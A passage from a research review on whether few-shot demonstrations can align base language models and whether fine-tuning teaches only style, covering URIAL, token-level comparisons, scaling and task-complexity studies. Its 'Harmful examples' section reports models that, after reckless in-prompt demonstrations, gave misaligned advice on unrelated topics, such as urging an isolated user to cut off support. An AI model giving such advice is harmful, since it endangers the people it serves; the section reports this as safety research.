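| Format | 2.60 | 2.83 | 2.98 |
| Format and system prompt | 3.25 | 3.55 | 3.81 |
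| Examples | 4.28 | 4.43 | 4.73 |
| All three | 4.19 | 4.46 | 4.83 |

The examples matter most. The 7B model with examples did better than the 70B model without them, and adding the other parts to the examples changed the average very little. In the 7B model, the smallest, adding the system prompt to the examples did raise the safety score from 4.17 to 5.00, while lowering helpfulness from 4.36 to 4.25. This is another reason to discount the low safety score of Lin and colleagues' retrieval baseline, which had no system prompt.

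Zhao and colleagues tested what the model takes from the examples by altering them. Their version of URIAL's prompt kept the energy question but replaced the other two with a math problem and instructions for deep-frying a turkey. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, the intact examples scored 6.99 and the answers alone scored 6.94. The questions alone scored 5.90, which is worse than using no examples. This fits Han's explanation that a list of questions leads the model to write another question.

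Giving each question the answer to a different one lowered the score to 5.04. The score was 6.24 with random answers from the same category, such as one coding answer for another, and 4.13 with answers from other categories. With six examples, swapping the answers reduced Llama-3.1-8B's score to 2.13 on a scale that starts at 1. The model apparently learned from the prompt that answers need not fit their questions.

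These results differ from earlier findings on classification and multiple-choice tasks, where random labels in the demonstrations did little harm. For chat, most of the benefit seems to come from the style of the example answers, but only if their content does not contradict the questions.

Hua and colleagues tried to measure the effect of individual style features. They scored a base model's answers with and without a given demonstration in the prompt, and took the average difference as the demonstration's effect. They then had GPT-4o rewrite 20 informative examples in several styles. The original examples raised the average score by 0.18 points. Versions with longer answers raised it by 0.37, versions with a more human tone by 0.54, and versions that combined length, human tone and a three-part structure (introduction, numbered steps, summary) by 1.02.

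Restyling affected safety examples differently. Twenty unmodified examples of refusals raised the safety score by 1.93 points, and rewriting them to refuse first and then offer useful guidance increased the gain to 2.19. Rewriting them in the combined style reduced the gain to 0.31. The style that makes ordinary answers more appealing therefore makes refusals less effective as examples.

The best set of three, with two informative examples and one refusal, scored 4.16 on Llama-2-7B, compared with 4.15 for URIAL. It scored 4.60 on Mistral-7B, compared with URIAL's 4.50, and slightly below URIAL on OLMo-7B. So an automatic procedure can match URIAL's handwritten examples but hardly improves on them.

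GPT-4o also judged the answers in this study, and some of the measured effects may reflect its preferences. Changing only the tone of the examples increased their effect on the factuality score from 0.77 to 1.25. The rewriting may have improved the content, but a judge that gives higher factuality scores to answers with a pleasant tone would produce the same result. Hua and colleagues acknowledge this kind of bias and recommend human evaluation.

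### Knowledge, tools and precise instructions

Most of these tests reward answers that read well. Huang and colleagues also ran Llama 2 on three benchmarks with more objective scoring, and the results were mixed.

On Natural Questions, a set of 3,610 factual questions, the 13B base model answered 36.3% correctly with no added prompt and 30.2% with URIAL, while the chat model answered 21.8% correctly. The order was the same at 7B and 70B. Huang and colleagues conclude that both fine-tuning and prompting weaken a model's use of its knowledge. However, the scoring only checks whether the right answer appears in the first sentence, which penalizes any reply that starts with a greeting or restates the question, so some of the apparent loss of knowledge could be a difference in style.

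The second benchmark, T-Eval, tests the steps involved in using software tools, such as planning and reviewing results. URIAL beat the chat model at 13B (45.5 against 39.8) and 70B (46.9 against 41.3), but not at 7B. The advantage at 13B is fragile, since replacing only the symbols that separate questions from answers lowered URIAL's score to 35.7, below the chat model's. The researchers also used only 100 samples.

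URIAL did worst on IF-Eval, whose 541 prompts contain instructions that a program can check. The 7B model averaged 20.6% with URIAL, 26.5% with no added prompt and 41.5% after Meta's chat training. The 70B model with URIAL averaged 31.1%, still well below the 7B chat model. URIAL probably did poorly because its three demonstrations establish one kind of answer, which the model keeps to even when the user asks for something else.

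Fine-tuning on a small dataset can leave the same weakness. The Llama 2 models that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples scored about the same as URIAL on IF-Eval at every size. Fine-tuning on 56,000 examples from GPT-4 worked better, with 43.5% at 70B compared with 31.0% for LIMA's data. Following precise instructions seems to require many more examples than adopting an assistant's manner does.

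### Harmful examples

If a model imitates the examples in its prompt, bad examples are a risk. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models eight demonstrations of reckless advice on either money or extreme sports, then asked questions on other subjects. They were testing for emergent misalignment, in which bad behavior spreads beyond the subject of the examples.

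After the financial demonstrations, 28.6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk or other dangerous topics were misaligned. The figure was 1.1% when the same advice appeared in the prompt as documents to consult. When one user felt isolated after moving abroad, the model told them to cut off their existing social support. Another language model judged the answers, but people who rated a sample without knowing which condition each answer came from found a similar gap.

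Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none, so the risk depends on the model. These tests also gave chat models deliberately harmful examples, whereas Han gave a base model the answers of a well-behaved assistant. But both Han and Lin and colleagues presented their examples in the form that caused the problem, as answers for the model to continue. A developer who retrieves demonstrations from a large store should therefore check the store for bad advice as well as bad style.

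### Using demonstrations to train the model

Demonstrations in a prompt can also serve as a means of fine-tuning. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question $x$ and a demonstration $c$ of how to answer it, and the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its predictions for each token toward the teacher's by reducing

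$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi$ the teacher. (In practice, the researchers got better results with the two distributions in the opposite order.) Unlike Askell and colleagues' context distillation, which used one fixed prompt, this method gives each question its own demonstration, and the student learns from answers it wrote itself, including its mistakes.

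The main advantage over SFT is that the model forgets less. A model trained with this method on three skills in turn kept the earlier ones, while a model trained with SFT lost much of each skill once training moved on to the next. The method also taught new facts more thoroughly. After training on questions about natural disasters in 2025, the model answered 98% of indirect questions about them correctly, compared with 80% after SFT.

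The method's performance depends on how well the model learns from its prompt. It did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points better at 7 billion parameters and 7 points better at 14 billion. It also requires about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT, and the student model sometimes learns to use phrases such as "Based on the text..." when there is no text.

Most of these experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is already a chat model, and each demonstration answered the same question the model was asked, whereas Han's examples answered similar questions. Shenfeld and colleagues also found it difficult to make large changes in how a model writes, such as getting a model to reason step by step if it did not already do so. Turning a base model into a chat model is also a large change, and they did not test whether the method can do it.

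## Does fine-tuning teach only style? The evidence from 2023 to 2026

Demonstrations in a prompt don't change a model's weights, so when a base model given a few of them answers like a chat model, that ability must come from pretraining or from the prompt. URIAL's prompt is only about 1,000 tokens long and doesn't cover most of the subjects users ask about, which leaves pretraining as the main source. This supports the superficial alignment hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues' claim that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches it a format.

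The argument holds for the answers a prompted model gives, but it doesn't settle whether fine-tuning adds anything beyond them. Most results in which prompting matched fine-tuning came from a model judge, which can score two models equally even when they differ in how well they do arithmetic or follow exact instructions.

### Comparing base and chat models token by token

For more direct evidence, Lin and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-chat write a full answer to an instruction, always choosing the most likely token. At each position in that answer, they gave the base model the instruction and the chat model's answer up to that point. They then recorded how highly the base model ranked the chat model's next token among all possible tokens.

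Over 1,000 instructions, the base model ranked 77.7% of the chat model's tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The rest were mostly words that set tone or structure, such as "Thank," "However" and "Here," or words used in refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry." Most of the words that carried facts ranked first. In one answer, these included both the key word "Chihuahua" and details of the breed's size. The two models also agreed more as the answer went on. Two other pairs, in which the chat model was tuned only with SFT, gave similar results.

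These percentages make the models look more alike than they are. In a 300-token answer, a rate of 77.7% still means about 67 places where the base model would have chosen a different token. The first of these could send its answer in another direction, but the test doesn't show where, because it continues from the chat model's token each time. By the middle of the answer, the base model has a long stretch of polite, organized text to continue, which works much like a demonstration. The growing agreement is therefore good evidence that a base model can continue an assistant's answer, but weaker evidence that it could have written one. Almost any two good models would also agree on some tokens, because much of any fluent text is easy to predict.

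A small share of tokens can also matter a great deal. For example, changing "can" to "cannot" reverses an answer. In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. One trained version's predictions were almost identical to the base model's at more than 98% of token positions, but it solved 25% of the problems from a 2024 math competition, while the base model solved 8%.

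The researchers then let the base model write the solutions but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two differed strongly. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens, about 38 per solution, raised the base model's accuracy to 25%. In the opposite experiment, replacing about 5% of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices lowered accuracy to 8%, even though most of those choices looked reasonable.

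So a low share of changed tokens doesn't show that the model's abilities barely changed. The team still sees training as steering the base model toward solutions it could already reach, because the trained model's first choice at these positions was usually among the base model's top three. But the trained model had to supply those choices, and comparing the two models determined where they were needed. The experiment also concerns reinforcement learning on math, and SFT changed the predictions at many more positions.

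### Skills that improve with more examples

If fine-tuning taught only style, a few examples should be enough. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this by fine-tuning base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples, up to 10,000 where the data allowed. They measured performance on math, coding, instruction following and questions that require two steps of reasoning. It followed a power law,

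$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $P$ is accuracy, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ depends on the model and task. If $b$ were 4, for example, 16 times as many examples would double the accuracy.

To separate style from skill, they had GPT-4o classify the models' mistakes on the math and two-step questions. Formatting mistakes leveled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning mistakes kept falling as the number of examples grew to 1,000 and then to the full dataset.

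They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on two sets of 1,000 examples. The version trained on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, solved 46.5% of the test problems, while the version trained on LIMA's general examples solved 14.7%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to these problems, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the math version 0.24% of the time. This is a serious problem for studies that rely on win rates, including Han's, although the judge preferred the more accurate model on the two-step questions.

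These results show that fine-tuning improves more than style, but not that it creates new abilities. Raghavendra and colleagues allow that the models may have learned to apply reasoning they already had. Their experiment with recent news gives similar evidence. They wrote 100 two-step questions about events after Llama 3's training data ended, such as "Who is the father of the artist with Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023?", and put the relevant news item in the prompt. The base model answered 34% correctly. Fine-tuning on LIMA, which teaches the model to answer like an assistant, raised this to 48%, and fine-tuning on older two-step questions raised it to 71%.

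### Where in the network the change happens

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, proposed a stricter test of what counts as superficial. In a language model, a stack of layers turns the text so far into a vector $h$, and a final matrix $W$ turns $h$ into a score for each possible next token. The researchers left the layers of base Llama 2 unchanged and trained only an adjustment $\Delta W$, so that the scores $(W+\Delta W)h$ led to predictions as close as possible to the chat model's. Whatever this adjustment could reproduce, they called superficial. These are the results for the 13B model, in percent:

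| Version | Math problems solved | Harmful answers | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.6 | 80 | 23 |
| Base with URIAL | 17.7 | 5 | 50 |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA | 11.4 | 82 | 51 |
| Output layer adjusted | 22.6 | 0 | 55 |
| Llama-2-chat | 32.4 | 0 | 71 |

The adjustment reproduced all of the improvement in safety, but only about three-fifths of it in math and two-thirds in truthfulness. In one math problem, the adjusted model set out the steps as a chat model would, but then added \$204, \$160 and \$330 to get \$894. The chat model got the correct total, \$694. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment also involves deeper knowledge, which the output layer cannot supply.

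That conclusion assumes that a change deeper in the network means new knowledge. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In one test, models had to classify negated statements about geography as true or false, such as the statement that Lyon is not in Italy. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states, separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly in all six base models, but some of the models' own answers were much worse. On a scale where 0 is chance and 4.54 is the maximum, the base version of OLMo 2 scored 0.80. The base version of Apertus, another open model, scored −0.88, so it tended to rate false statements as more likely to be true. After SFT, OLMo 2 scored 3.36 and Apertus scored 4.54.

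The information was already in these base models, and fine-tuning taught them to use it in their answers. Laubrock combined layers from the base and fine-tuned versions and traced the improvement mainly to layers 9 to 16, around the middle of the network. Chen and colleagues' method might classify a change there as deep knowledge, even though the model had no new facts to learn.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at using the information it represents. The models' scores for judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text fell by 0.34 on average after fine-tuning. Adding 2,000 correctly labeled news texts to a small fine-tuning set raised OLMo 2's score on unseen news to 4.28, close to perfect, but made its judgments of short chat messages worse than chance. The model had learned from the training examples which signs of AI writing to use, and those signs did not carry over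 to chat messages.

### Measuring how much fine-tuning has to add

Part of this disagreement is about words, since the hypothesis does not define "knowledge" or "capabilities." In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues replace them with the length of a computer program. A task $T$ consists of a range of inputs, such as math problems, and a rule for scoring the outputs. Its complexity at a target score $\delta$, for someone who already has a model with weights $\theta$, is

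$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}.$$

This is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the score when it can use the model, not counting the size of the model itself. The hypothesis is then that many tasks would require a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

This puts prompts and fine-tuning on the same scale. A program can contain a prompt, a small training set, or an adapter (added weights like those QLoRA trains), along with the code to apply it. Text counts at its length after the model compresses it, so text the model predicts well takes up few bits.

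The researchers tested Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and SmolLM3 3B, mostly using copies saved at the end of the first stage of pretraining. With no help, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A 4,358-bit program, about half a kilobyte, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4.

Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, fine-tuning on a subset of the data among medium-length ones, and adapters among the longest. The best scores on IF-Eval, the benchmark of checkable instructions on which URIAL did poorly, required programs of slightly more than 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes). A few demonstrations may hold too little information for that task.

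Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the definition to answer both earlier objections. The definition includes a target score, so a task can have low complexity at 70% accuracy and high complexity at 95%. Raghavendra and colleagues' rising curves are therefore not a contradiction. The answer to Chen and colleagues is that adapting only Olmo 3 7B's output layer produced programs that were neither short nor accurate, so failure with that method doesn't show that a task needs a lot of new information.

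The second answer is convincing, but the first depends partly on changing the hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues made a claim about formats, and half a kilobyte can convey more than a format, such as a way of breaking a problem into steps. The information a model needs for a task may therefore be very small and still include more than style.

The comparison with fully trained models is also less favorable to the hypothesis than the short programs are. The best math score that any program got from pretrained SmolLM3 was 58.4%, compared with 82.8% after the developers' post-training (SFT and later stages). The program that achieved this 58.4% was about $5 \times 10^{10}$ bits long, roughly the size of all the model's weights, so it amounted to storing a second, fine-tuned model. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly changed the score.

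The researchers conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training makes it much easier to reach. But the 24-point difference suggests that post-training also added something. Some of the difference may come from familiarity with the test, because SmolLM3's post-training data included questions based on GSM8K's training set. The post-training data totaled 37.5 billion tokens, vastly more than LIMA's 1,000 examples.

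No algorithm can compute $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, so every reported length is an upper bound, based on the shortest program anyone has found. Finding a short program proves that the task is simple for someone who has the model, which supports the hypothesis for that task, but failing to find one doesn't refute it. The length also leaves out the work of finding the program, which may be most of the work in practice.

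### What a prompt can draw on

If a short prompt is enough to produce chat behavior, the base model must already connect instructions with suitable answers. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on LIMA's answers with the instructions left blank, so the training never showed which answer belonged to which instruction. The resulting model still won 43.3% of comparisons with a version trained on both instructions and answers, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model won 2.4% of comparisons with that same version.

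The base model could already match answers to instructions. In 80.4% of cases it gave the right answer a higher probability than an answer to a different instruction, about the same as the fine-tuned model's 77.4%. But it gave both answers a low probability compared with other continuations. In Zhao and colleagues' prompting experiments, demonstrations that contained only answers worked almost as well as complete ones, which fits this result well.

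The training answers did not even have to suit the test instructions. A model fine-tuned only to write poems from titles won about 23% of comparisons and could produce recipes or biographies on request, though training on chess games did not help. Hewitt and colleagues then skipped fine-tuning and adjusted the base model's token probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules slowly raised the chance of ending the answer, discouraged repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. With them, the base model won 24.4% of comparisons. Both win rates are far below parity, so these shortcuts show only that a recognizable answer is easy to get.

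Base models may also have a suitable character to imitate. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal states of chat models while the models answered normally and while they played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The researchers subtracted the average state across the roles from the average normal state to get a direction they called the Assistant Axis. They then had the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B complete openings such as "My job is to" while adding this direction to the models' internal states.

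The base models described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often as people with a religious purpose. They also used words such as "friendly" and "kind" more often. Lu and colleagues suggest that the assistant character comes mainly from helpful human characters in the pretraining data, and that later training adds features such as being an AI. If so, demonstrations may work partly by making such a character the most likely author of the next answer.

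The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for their other finding on base models, that the main differences between characters are nearly the same in base and chat Gemma. For that comparison, the base model processed text the chat model had written, and Lin and colleagues' token analysis has the same weakness.

### Chatbot text in pretraining data

All of this assumes that a base model has learned from ordinary human writing. That is a fair assumption for Llama 2, whose pretraining data ends in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. Newer models have learned from a web that contains a lot of chatbot output, and some developers deliberately add instructions and answers to pretraining data. Hewitt and colleagues noted in 2024 that this practice was becoming common, so they repeated their experiments with an early OLMo model whose developers had not intentionally included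 such data, and got similar results.

The amount of chatbot text in a base model's training data is usually unknown. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, write that training on other models' output "cannot be excluded" for recent Llama and Mistral base models. They compare OpenAI's older davinci-002 to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which scientists value because it is uncontaminated. They did not measure how much of the models' training data came from other models.

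Indirect evidence suggests that base models learn some chat behavior during pretraining. According to *Base LLMs refuse too*, a set of base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models. In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, chat fine-tuning strengthened a refusal mechanism that the base model already had. LLaMA 1, whose training data predates ChatGPT, did not fit this pattern. In Laubrock's test of negated statements, the base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 scored perfectly, unlike those of OLMo 2 and Apertus. Laubrock presumes that instruction-like text in pretraining is the reason, but did not test this.

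The distinction between pretraining and fine-tuning could disappear. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a way to turn web documents into billions of instructions with answers, using about 18 million templates based on real users' queries. Models pretrained from scratch on this data alone gave better free-form answers than models pretrained in the usual way on the same number of tokens.

Such data may help explain why the newer base models in Zhao and colleagues' tests did fairly well without any demonstrations, while Llama 2 13B did badly in Huang and colleagues' tests. Such data also makes results from newer models harder to interpret. When a recent base model answers well after three examples, the ability was in its weights before fine-tuning, but the model may have learned it from text that resembles fine-tuning data.
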